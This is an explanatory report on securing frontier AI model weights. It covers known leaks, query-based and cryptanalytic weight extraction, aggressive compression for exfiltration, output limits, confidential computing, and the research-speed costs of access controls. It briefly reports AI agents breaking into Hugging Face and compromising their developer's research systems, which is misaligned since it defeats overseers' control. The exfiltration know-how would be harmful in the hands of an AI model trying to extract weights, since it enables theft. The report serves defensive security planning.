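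All this may be worth it for a model that can automate AI research, but the standard includes no way for a company to serve a model to millions of customers.

### The weights that have got out

Two leaks of leading models are well known. A download link for Llama appeared on the forum 4chan in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights with researchers. In January 2024, a compressed, watermarked version of an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. RAND counts these as one known case, "and arguably two", of an irreversible leak of a model among the most capable of its time.

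In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders. No limit on its own employees' access would have helped.

The International AI Safety Report had identified no confirmed theft as of December 2025. Since then, there has been at least one relevant break-in, at Fireworks AI, a California company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks by criminals. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6, 2026. On October 24 the attackers returned through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

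The hackers reached some customers' model weights. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes these weights as incomplete, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) calls them unfinished. The first term might mean fragments of a file, and the second might mean whole checkpoints from a training run that was still going.

Either could be useful to a thief. A late checkpoint may work almost as well as the final model, and RAND warns that for some designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. However, neither report links the weights to a frontier developer. The criminals seem to have wanted access to AI models that they could resell, and the weights may just have happened to be there.

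No theft of a frontier developer's closed weights appears to have become public since December 2025. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large distillation campaigns. Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, so it doesn't require a copy of the weights.

In all three cases, someone other than the company that owned the weights was holding them. The cases show that outside copies leak, but not that they are the main danger, because the evidence is biased toward leaks that become public. A model on a public forum is impossible to miss, and a company that stores data for thousands of customers has to tell them about a breach. A spy agency that copied weights from a developer's own data center would tell nobody, so we can't infer from these cases how often inside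 copies leak.

### Why the number of boundaries is growing

Meanwhile, developers have been putting their models in more places. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude would be available through the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Developers do this because no single company has enough chips for them, and because many customers already buy their other services from one of the three. Selling through a cloud company doesn't always create a copy there, since the developer can pass the requests back to its own servers. When a copy is created, there is another security boundary to protect, with staff the developer didn't hire. If three clouds each had an independent 1 percent yearly risk, together they would add about three percentage points to the yearly total.

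A developer could serve its most capable model from one cloud and put only weaker models on other clouds. It would lose some sales, and customers couldn't get the most capable model from another cloud during an outage.

Governments are adding copies too. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three national laboratories. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American national security agencies working in classified environments. Such copies are hard to avoid, because a computer on a classified network can't send queries to a company's public servers, so using the model there requires putting the weights on that network.

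Copies at classified sites may be safer than most. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material, and a classified site should already have much of that. Its security boundary may be stronger than any of the developer's own.

The developer probably can't search a classified network for untracked copies, so it has to rely on the agency to count them and to delete the old weights whenever a new model arrives.

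## How can researchers work without reading the weights?

After a company deletes its stray copies, many of its staff still need to use the remaining ones. At SL3, RAND wants all access to every copy to go through a hardened interface, a reviewed way of using the weights that stops the user from copying them out. A company can restrict what users may ask the model to do, how much data they can take away, or what they can carry out of the room. RAND describes a design for each and lets security teams reject any of them or add others.

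### Reviewed functions

The strictest design gives users a short menu of functions, pieces of software that each take an input and return a result. The security team checks every function and certifies that it would be hard to use for extracting the full weights. A chatbot offers only one function, which takes text and returns tokens.

Fine-tuning needs more functions, because training means measuring how wrong a model's answer is and then working backward through the model to find what to change. RAND suggests two, open only to trusted researchers. In the forward pass, the researcher sends in vectors, the rows of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and receives the output of the model's final layer. The researcher then calculates the error on their own machine. In the backward pass, they send in gradients, which describe how the error would change if that output changed slightly,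 and receive the corresponding gradients for the original input. Neither function returns any weights. RAND doesn't explain how the weights get updated, but presumably the server does that and keeps the result.

The hard part is telling which functions are safe. For example, a function that returns the weight at a given position in the file would let a user copy the whole model. A single weight is worthless, but a program could call the function for every position. A one-terabyte file holds 500 billion weights at two bytes each, so at a million calls a second, the program would have all of them in under six days.

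The leak in RAND's other example is harder to spot. A loss function is the formula that scores how wrong a model's answer is. Researchers like to try new ones, so they might reasonably ask for a function that runs the model, applies any formula they choose and returns the score. But an engineer could write a formula that returns the value of a weight, and so again read the weights one at a time. A reviewer therefore has to work out what a user could learn from billions of calls, including calls with inputs that no honest researcher would send.

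### What people have recovered through queries

An ordinary customer interface can leak a small part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. Their copy was accurate except for a transformation that no query could reveal. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo (how many numbers it uses internally to represent each token) and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment.

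The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-weight version of Llama, it has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 percent of the total. The method also relied on features that let customers see and adjust the probabilities behind each token. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use. RAND's menu allows a public service to return logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, but the result from Carlini and colleagues is a good reason to return only tokens. If customers need the scores, a company can alter them slightly. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a way to do this that hides the model's width without making its answers much worse.

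More restricted interfaces still reveal roughly how large a model is. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested 32 open models using only response times and the probability of each token the model chose. Their estimates of width were off by 23 percent on average. For models with at least three billion weights, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53 percent. They recovered no weights, and each large model took more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million tokens.

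Nobody appears to have published a recovery of all the weights of a production language model through queries. *From Models to Services* (November 2026), a survey of attacks on AI services, still cites the 2024 last-layer result when it covers the weights of such models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that an attacker who can see the logits can efficiently learn to imitate any model in a broad class. This is efficiency in the mathematical sense, so the number of queries could still be impractical.

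RAND's forward pass looks riskier than a chatbot because it accepts vectors. According to Carlini and colleagues, older methods of recovering a whole network failed on production models because those models accept only tokens, use different internal formulas, contain extra components such as attention, are far larger, and return rounded numbers.

Researchers have since overcome three of these obstacles, at least in small models. In December 2026, Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete transformer block with about one million weights (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*). A large language model is mostly a stack of dozens of such blocks. The test block had modern formulas and components, and in the most coarsely rounded number format, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1 percent. The researchers chose the input vectors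 themselves, which is close to what RAND's forward pass would allow. Someone who misused the forward pass would therefore get past the tokens-only obstacle as well.

Model size remains a serious obstacle to stealing weights this way. Zheng and colleagues worked on one artificial block. The concurrent research they cite covered several layers, but it also used small artificial models, and the outputs were more detailed and more precise. Zheng and colleagues' method also needs a lot of data. Each answer contained 256 numbers, and they used 0.26 to 0.47 queries per weight, or roughly 67 to 120 numbers for every weight recovered. If that ratio held for a one-terabyte model, a thief would have to take out at least 67 terabytes. A company can defend against such methods by capping how much data its vector functions return, even when the security team has approved those functions.

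### Output limits

Under RAND's second design, researchers can run any code on a secure server that holds the weights. In RAND's example, one connection only carries code and data into the server, and another only carries results out, at a capped rate. A malicious program could read every weight, but sending them all out would take a very long time.

RAND gives three sample limits. For a one-terabyte model, they work out as follows:

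- 1 percent of the weights per year is 10 GB.
- 400 kilobytes an hour is about 3.5 GB a year.
- 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts is 600 GB a year.

The monthly quotas would let out 60 times as much data as the 1 percent rule allows. Even one account could take 12 GB a year, slightly more than the rule's limit. The quotas are safe only if a thief controls few of the accounts.

The thief may not need the whole terabyte, either. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, though it would prefer a larger factor. At a tenth, one account would need about eight years to take the weights out, and 50 accounts would need two months. A factor of ten is not very cautious, because storing four bits per weight instead of 16 and taking only a quarter of the weights would already make the theft 16 times smaller.

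Research from January 2026 suggests that a thief could compress a model further than companies do. Companies compress models in ways that let them run quickly, but a thief can accept a file that doesn't work on arrival and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) used this difference to compress a small model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold, with only a 1.6 percent drop in accuracy on a general-knowledge exam. The repair used about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training.

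The evidence for larger models is weaker. Brown and colleagues also compressed a model with seven billion weights to about 1.5 bits per weight, with a much smaller repair. It answered 48.5 percent of the exam questions correctly, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a model with 70 billion weights, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on a working model.

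The table shows how long a thief would need at a steady rate under each limit.

| What the thief has to take out | 400 KB an hour | 1% a year | One account, 1 GB a month | 50 accounts, 1 GB a month each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB (the full file) | 285 years | 100 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 100 GB (tenfold discount) | 29 years | 10 years | 8 years | 2 months |
| 62.5 GB (16-fold compression) | 18 years | 6 years | 5 years | 5 weeks |
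| 6.25 GB (160-fold compression, unproven) | 21 months | 7.5 months | 6 months | 4 days |

The longer a theft takes, the more time the company has to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the company has the same chance of detecting the theft every day. If that chance is 1 percent, a theft that takes 20 months succeeds about 0.2 percent of the time, one that takes two months 54 percent, and one that takes four days 96 percent.

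People can also use a monthly quota all at once, which is another weakness. With 160-fold compression, seven account holders could take the whole model out in a day. An hourly limit prevents this, but it annoys honest researchers who need one large file.

Suppose a company wants any theft to take at least ten years, even if everyone colludes. If the weights can be compressed 16-fold, all the accounts together could take out 6.25 GB a year, or about 10 MB a month for each of 50 people. With 160-fold compression, each person would get about 1 MB a month, enough for a long novel in plain text or a few detailed charts.

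At SL4, RAND extends the limit to all network traffic leaving a protected setup and wants hardware to enforce it, for example cables that can't carry data any faster. Its sample limit is 5 percent of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. All users of the setup would share roughly 400 tokens of plain text per second, which a single busy server could exceed. This seems too low for a public service, and RAND says more research is needed to set the limit properly.

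RAND's experts had a heated argument about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The numbers above partly support the critics, since a limit high enough for large research files may also let out a well-compressed model. But even the tightest limits allow text and summary statistics, which are all that many experiments need to send out.

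### Sealed rooms

RAND's third design is for work that needs complete freedom. Engineers can run any code and view as much output as they like, but only on an isolated network whose computers have no outside connections and no working USB ports or Bluetooth. Guards make sure nobody brings a storage device in or out.

This design relies on the safe assumption that people can't carry much data in their heads or on paper. A printed page holds about 3,000 characters, or 1.5 kilobytes of weights, so a terabyte of weights would fill more than four million pages even after 160-fold compression. But a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte without compression. The security of the room therefore depends almost entirely on the search at the door, and RAND warns that searches may get harder as more everyday objects contain digital devices. RAND also considers the design expensive and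 difficult to scale up.

Results still have to leave the room, since an engineer who fixes a bug will want to use the fix elsewhere. At SL5, RAND requires several people to review everything that leaves the isolated network, and each storage device may hold no more than about a hundredth of the weights. The monthly total may not exceed 50 GB, the same as 50 researchers with 1 GB each, so this limit would not by itself stop someone from stealing the weights gradually. The reviewers would have to recognize compressed weights in a file that looks like ordinary results.

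### Which work fits which design

RAND notes that many existing ways of working, including popular debugging and interpretability software, don't fit any of the three designs. The table matches six common tasks to the designs. RAND itself suggests using reviewed functions for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers and encouraging the better ones. The other matches are based on what each task usually needs.

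| Task | What people usually need | Best fit | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions in, answers out | Reviewed functions | Tests that look inside the model: output limit |
| Fine-tuning | Training data in; the tuned model stays on the server | Reviewed functions | New training methods: output limit |
| Reinforcement learning | Many answers, a score for each, repeated updates | Reviewed functions | New loss formulas: output limit |
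| Debugging | Error messages and intermediate values | Output limit | Faults visible only in the raw numbers: sealed room |
| Performance engineering | Timings, on a model of the right shape | Random weights, no access needed | Checks on the real model: output limit |
| Interpretability | The model's internal activity, sometimes its weights | Output limit, with the analysis on the server | Open-ended exploration: sealed room |

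Most evaluation needs no special access. Reinforcement learning produces huge amounts of text, but that text can stay on the server with the model. The researcher may only need to see the scores and a few samples.

Performance engineers, who make models run faster, can do much of their work without the real weights. They can fill a model of the same shape with random numbers and measure its speed on an ordinary machine. They still need the real model to check that a faster version gives good answers. Random numbers are less reliable for testing models that send each token to a few specialized parts, called experts, because the real weights determine which experts are busy.

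To debug a crash, engineers often save the contents of the program's memory to a file. If the machine was running the model, that file may contain the complete weights, so it has to stay inside the server or the sealed room.

### Running interpretability experiments remotely

Researchers already do some interpretability work remotely, although it looks like the hardest case. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tools for studying models too large for most universities to run. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, which turns it into a list of steps to carry out inside the model. A shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), then runs the steps on a model it hosts. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European version, which queues requests and sends the results back to the researcher.

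With these tools, researchers can record a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and change them to see how the answer changes, without having a copy of the model on their own machines. So a company could probably keep the people who design experiments off the servers that hold the weights and still do most of this kind of research.

The tools don't keep the weights secret because they serve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The software behind *eDIF* lets users inspect and alter the model's parameters as well as its activations, so it would fail a review for the same reason as a function that returns one weight at a time. A company with secret weights would have to remove such features or put the whole system behind an output limit.

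An output limit would force researchers to run their analysis on the server and take out only a chart or a table, because activations take up a lot of space. In a model with 100 layers and a width of 8,192, recording one vector per layer at two bytes per number takes about 1.6 megabytes for each token. A monthly quota of 1 GB would cover about 610 tokens, or one page of text.

Activations can also reveal weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) presents a method for recovering the weights of one component of a transformer from chosen inputs and their outputs. A customer can't easily do this to a complete model, because other parts of the model produce the component's input and transform its output before anyone sees it. An interpretability tool that lets a researcher set the component's input and read its output directly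 would remove that protection. The table therefore recommends an output limit for interpretability tools, even ones that never return weights.

### Confidential computing

Under any of these designs, the servers' administrators and the staff of a cloud company that owns the machines might still be able to read the weights from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the chip, even while the data is in use. When the server starts, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. The weights' owner can check this record before releasing the decryption key, so that only approved software can decrypt the weights.

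In 2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next big step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production. By 2026, major chipmakers and cloud companies were selling it. *AI Security Priorities* mentions projects by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to use it for running models in production. The paper also says that a large gap remains between demonstrations and working systems, that the industry has no common standard for checking the signed records, and that little of the work covers training or research.

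Confidential computing now appears to slow running models only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with and without the protection. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed, while unadapted standard software lost 30 to 40 percent. Training on eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, and they tested only one machine. They expect the protection to be harder to provide for frontier training, which uses thousands of chips across many machines.

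The protection also disables the tools that show in detail how long each step on the chip takes, because precise timings could leak secrets. Performance engineers rely heavily on these tools, which is another reason for them to use random weights on an unprotected machine.

Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out. They describe the weights as encrypted in the chip's main memory too. However, *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the hardware controls which programs can read that memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone with physical access and the right equipment might therefore be able to read them. RAND similarly warned in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips had no protection against physical attacks.

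The protection must also cover every machine that handles the weights, because one unprotected part can break it. Jain and colleagues report that most models still run without this protection. They suggest scrambling the order of the weights in memory to make them harder to steal by copying the memory. This wouldn't stop someone who had taken over the software that runs the model.

RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at SL4. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the chip must generate the encryption key and never release it, and the chip must run only audited programs that return nothing but the model's answers. Current AI chips seem to fail the first condition. The third depends on the developer, because a protected chip will run an approved program even if it leaks the weights. Anyone who approves programs can therefore let the weights out, so approvers belong on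 the access list and approvals need a two-person rule.

Requiring audited programs also rules out a lot of research. An evaluation team can work with one approved program for months, but an interpretability researcher may write ten new ones in a day.

### Sealed devices

At SL5, RAND would enforce these restrictions in hardware, inside the tamperproof devices it proposes for serving users. Each device would accept only certain loss formulas for fine-tuning, chosen so that all the requests it received in its lifetime could not together reveal the weights. No administrator or approved program could bypass this limit, so nobody would have raw access to the copy inside.

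*AI Security Priorities* calls its version a secure weight module. The module would have no operating system and would keep the weights in a separate memory that the developer could write to only once. Its fixed circuits would be unable to carry the weights to the output. The goal is to lose less than 10 percent of normal performance. As of July 2026, the complete device was probably several years from production. Leading firms expected to need between 18 months and four years just to develop enclosures that could resist attacks by the most capable states.

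Heat is one reason tamperproof enclosures for AI chips take so long to develop. Existing tamperproof boxes for secret keys contain only simple chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that much of the research on tamperproof hardware deals with low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts. The enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. There is also no suitable standard to build to. RAND asks for "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels.

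A sealed device's answers can also reveal information about the weights. Cryptographers spent decades proving that a device can use a secret key without revealing it, but *AI Security Priorities* notes that no similar body of work exists for AI models. Even a perfectly sealed device would not have stopped Carlini and colleagues, who needed only the model's answers. The device would need strict limits on what it returns, such as tokens without probabilities.

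Sealed devices would also be much better for serving users than for research, because nobody could look inside the model. Work that needs direct access to the weights would stay on the isolated network, where a few people would still handle the weights and load them into each new device.

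## What does it cost in research speed?

Hardened interfaces keep the weights usable, but they slow some work down. Engineers have to spend time building and maintaining the interfaces. Researchers lose time when, for example, they have to request access, wait for a review, or travel to a sealed room, or when they run out of quota. Some experiments never happen because a researcher decides they aren't worth the trouble.

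These drawbacks affect different people. Infrastructure engineers have to build the interfaces when they could otherwise be making training faster. The added friction mostly slows interpretability researchers and engineers who debug models, because the popular software for both jobs is designed for full access to the weights. The effects of experiments that are never run are harder to trace. The company may never learn what it missed, and if an experiment would have revealed a safety problem, the company's customers and the public lose too.

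### How much time does friction take?

Only the work that people now do with raw access slows down, so a simple model is:

extra research time = share of work that needs raw access × slowdown on that work

Suppose a lab's 500 researchers do 10 percent of their work with raw access, and new rules make that part take 30 percent longer. The same research then takes 3 percent more time, as if the lab had lost about 15 people. The 10 and 30 percent figures are invented. The table shows how many extra researchers the lab would need, under other assumptions, to keep up its output.

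| Share of work that needs raw access | 10% longer | 30% longer | Twice as long | Four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 10% | 5 | 15 | 50 | 150 |
| 30% | 15 | 45 | 150 | 450 |
| 60% | 30 | 90 | 300 | 900 |

If the lab is willing to lose 25 researchers' worth of time, work that needs raw access can take up to 50 percent longer if it makes up 10 percent of the lab's work, but only about 8 percent longer if it makes up 60 percent. RAND argued in 2024 that most uses of the weights don't require flexible access to the whole file. This suggests that the share of work needing raw access is small at most labs, but RAND gave no figure.

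A small average loss can mean a large loss for one team. If 50 interpretability researchers do all of their work with raw access and the other 450 people do none, the lab still loses 3 percent, but those 50 people take 30 percent longer to do everything. Interpretability is partly safety research, so the lab could slow its safety work far more than its product work. It could avoid this by giving safety teams the new tools first. OpenAI did something similar when it moved research into more secure systems in August 2026, giving priority to safety and alignment work (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

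The model also gives every hour the same value, but an hour of delay is more expensive when it leaves chips idle. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. If each restart had needed a ten-minute approval, the cluster would have stood idle for another 70 hours, about 5 percent of the run. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, leaving 16,000 chips idle for that long would have cost $2.2 million. Software can restart a run without showing anyone the weights, so a company should approve automatic restarts once, in advance.

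A little engineering can remove some of the delay. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo gave the example of a researcher who wants to chart a statistic about the weights but has to work through an interface that lets out only 100 bits per second. A 100-kilobyte image of the chart would take more than two hours to arrive. If the server sends only the 200 numbers behind the chart and the researcher's own computer draws it, the wait is about a minute. Nevo argued that people can't take in more than 100 bits per second anyway.

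Staff may still dislike the restrictions. Nevo said some of the lab employees RAND interviewed complained about the idea of using only predefined code, which is one reason to offer them an output limit instead.

### What does it cost to build the interfaces?

Suppose the lab in the example needs 40 engineers for a year to build its interfaces, and ten to maintain them after that. After three years of use, it has spent 70 engineer-years on the interfaces and lost 45 researcher-years to friction. So when friction is low, engineering takes more staff time than friction does.

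The alternative to building the interfaces is to send everyone who needs the weights to a sealed room. If that makes their work take three times as long, the lab loses 100 researcher-years each year, or 300 over three years. The interfaces save 255 of those 300 and require 70 engineer-years, so they are well worth building.

A lab with 50 researchers would benefit much less from building the interfaces. It would lose 30 researcher-years to the sealed room over the same period, and the interfaces would save only about 25 of those, but building them might take nearly as many engineers as at a larger lab. Such a lab should probably use the sealed room or buy tools that someone else has built.

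The engineering figures are also invented, and a real set of interfaces seems to have no public price. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of what it takes to tighten security at a lab that is already running. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused many of its research jobs and reviewed each one to decide whether it could safely resume. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the new systems.

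OpenAI did not publish a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. That estimate excludes the new security systems and the lost research.

The comparison with weight protection is also imperfect, because OpenAI was mainly trying to contain its own models. Some of the work, such as isolating research jobs from the internet and reducing the number of permanent permissions, would also help against thieves. OpenAI had to make these changes in a hurry, and a lab that designs its interfaces before it needs them should be able to avoid much of the disruption.

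### What about experiments that nobody runs?

The formula includes the extra time researchers spend on experiments, but not the ideas they drop. Suppose a researcher has 20 small ideas a month, each of which takes an hour to test, and one of them usually works. If an access request adds an hour to every test, the researcher can test only ten ideas in the same 20 hours.

The number of discoveries lost depends on how well the researcher can guess which ideas are good. A researcher who always picks the best ten ideas loses none, but one who can't tell good ideas from bad misses half, about six a year. Open-ended interpretability work is probably closer to the second case, because people often look through a model without knowing what they will find.

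A company can count experiments before and after a new rule, and requests that researchers start and then abandon, but it can't count ideas that nobody mentions. OpenAI tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that this number reached a record in August 2026, even though strict new controls had started in July. That is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI's supply of chips and its use of coding agents had also grown, so the number might have been higher without the controls.

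### What has a lab measured?

No frontier developer appears to have published a measurement of how much its limits on weight access slow research. The closest thing is OpenAI's data on its computing during the events of summer 2026.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training. It then restored it with heavy restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release.

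On August 7, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by another 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

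Research may have lost more than 2 percent, even though the chips stayed busy. Researchers had presumably been using Astra because it was the best model for their work, and nobody knows how much less they learned from the others. The data also cover only one week, when teams were still moving to the new systems, so they are weak evidence of how much those systems will slow research once the move is over.

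A lab could lose less research speed by applying its strictest rules for protecting weights only to its best model and letting researchers develop their methods on an older or smaller one first. Suppose half of the raw-access work in the 500-person lab can move to a less protected model. The share of work that slows down drops from 10 to 5 percent, and the loss drops from the equivalent of 15 researchers to 7.5. This won't help someone who is studying a behavior that only the best model has.

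### Why does restricting conversation cost more than restricting a file?

Most public complaints about security at AI labs concern rules on who can talk about what. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was developing projects under a system called "tenting". SiliconANGLE (2025) says OpenAI tightened its security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January.

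OpenAI's tenting system was already in place in 2024, when the company was working on its o1 reasoning model. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI later refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. None of these reports gives a figure for the slowdown.

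It's unclear how much secrecy OpenAI gained in return. If critics of its shared code repository are right, some employees could have read code they weren't allowed to discuss openly, although OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere.

Tenting protects know-how, and RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights explains why that is harder than protecting weights. The study drew on consultations with 20 experts and defines five levels of protection, which match the levels for weights. It illustrates them with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data.

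| Protection | How Chen gets an answer |
|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a group chat |
| Level 1 | Chen reads the recipe in the other team's files |
| Level 2 | Chen's manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| Level 3 | The owner of the secret approves the request; a cleared researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe, and sends it through a monitored channel |
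| Level 4 | Two people must approve; the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen as the recipient |
| Level 5 | Chen doesn't know who is on the other team; the request goes through an office, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device |

RAND doesn't estimate how long this takes, but at level 5, at least four other people have to work on a question that one colleague could have answered in a minute. Chen also gets an answer only to the question Chen knew to ask. Seeing the full recipe might have led Chen to a better question, so this kind of secrecy probably prevents many more experiments than limiting copies of the weights does.

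The friction also affects far more of the working day, because nearly all researchers need ideas from other teams every week, while most can go a week without reading a weight file. Suppose 60 percent of the work in the 500-person lab depends on other teams' ideas, and that work takes 30 percent longer. The lab then loses the equivalent of 90 researchers, or 18 percent, six times the loss in the weights example.

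Better software can make up for limits on access to weights more easily than for limits on sharing know-how. A server can hold the weights, run an experiment and return a short result, but a colleague has to stop work to write a summary of what they know.

At the highest levels, the rules also affect employees' private lives. RAND's level 4 includes strict policies on international travel and a duty to report relationships. Level 5 bans remote work on protected ideas and may require people to live on site. It also limits each person to one compartment of the most sensitive secrets, which RAND considers particularly hard for AI research because it often combines ideas from several areas. Researchers might leave a lab over such rules, and could take their know-how with them.

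RAND's experts argued over the measures that would reduce productivity the most. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it would slow work down, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the lost productivity in a particular company.

A company can protect its weights and its know-how at different security levels. RAND gives the example of an organization that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. At level 2, people should share sensitive research only with those who need it, which RAND expects to add very little burden. A lab can therefore restrict access to its weights without imposing anything like tenting on its researchers, so complaints about tenting are weak evidence of how much limiting access to weights would slow research.

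### Can a lab in a race afford the delay?

Supporters of tight limits on access say that good interfaces recover most of the lost time. The weights example supports this claim if few people need raw access, and the sealed-room comparison shows how much time interfaces can save. Opponents answer that a lab racing against others can't accept even a small delay.

A 3 percent loss of research speed comes to about 11 days a year. According to RAND, better algorithms have roughly tripled what developers can do with a given amount of computing each year. If a lab's own progress follows that trend, it would need about 3 percent more chips to make up for falling 11 days behind. That is expensive, but a large lab could manage it. An 18 percent loss, as in the conversation example, would put the lab 66 days behind, and it would need 22 percent more chips.

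A theft can also reduce a lab's lead. Suppose the lab is six months ahead of a rival that would use stolen weights. The eleven days lost to the restrictions are about 6 percent of that lead. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the restrictions save more time than they take, on average, when they reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than six percentage points. RAND notes that stolen weights provide a working model but not the ability to build the next one, so a theft might erase only half the lead. The restrictions would then have to reduce the chance by 12 points.

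The likely thief and the closest competitor may be different organizations. An American lab may worry that a spy agency will steal its weights while it races another American lab that has no intention of stealing them. A lab that adds restrictions falls behind its competitor and bears the full loss from the delay. But much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A lab that considers only its own position will therefore choose too little security, even if its managers have estimated every risk correctly.

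If all the leading labs had to follow the same rules, none would fall behind the others by doing so, although labs in other countries might still gain. Without common rules, labs face some pressure to match the least careful competitor. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to assess dangerous models and decide what safeguards they need. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that an updated version lets OpenAI adjust its standards if another lab releases a high-risk model without similar protections.

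However, OpenAI did slow down in August 2026, when it announced the two-week training pause and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks is almost 4 percent of a year, slightly more than the yearly loss in the weights example. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that, after another pause, OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models under tighter controls.

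So a leading lab can accept a delay of this size and remain competitive. But it did so after an embarrassing public incident, and a lab may be less willing to lose 11 days every year to prevent a theft that hasn't happened.

A lab can also prepare now and apply the strictest rules later. RAND recommends starting early on whatever takes longest, such as secure buildings, staff screening and checks on suppliers. This spreads out the cost of building and postpones most of the slowdown in research until the lab has a model that justifies it.

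### Do AI agents make it cheaper?

AI agents already do much of the work that weight limits would slow down. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

Agents could reduce all three slowdowns. They can write much of the code for the interfaces, so the lab in the example might need fewer than 40 engineers. They can also reduce friction by working on the server that holds the weights and sending out only a short report. A researcher who runs four agents at once loses less time when one has to wait for approval. And if an agent fills in the access request, a researcher may test an idea that would otherwise seem too much trouble.

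OpenAI's experience gives some support to this. Staff reported that agents were especially good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped holding them. New interfaces will cause many problems of this kind.

But agents still need supervision. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. To help an agent that gets stuck on the protected server, a researcher may need to see more than a short report, which uses up the output limit.

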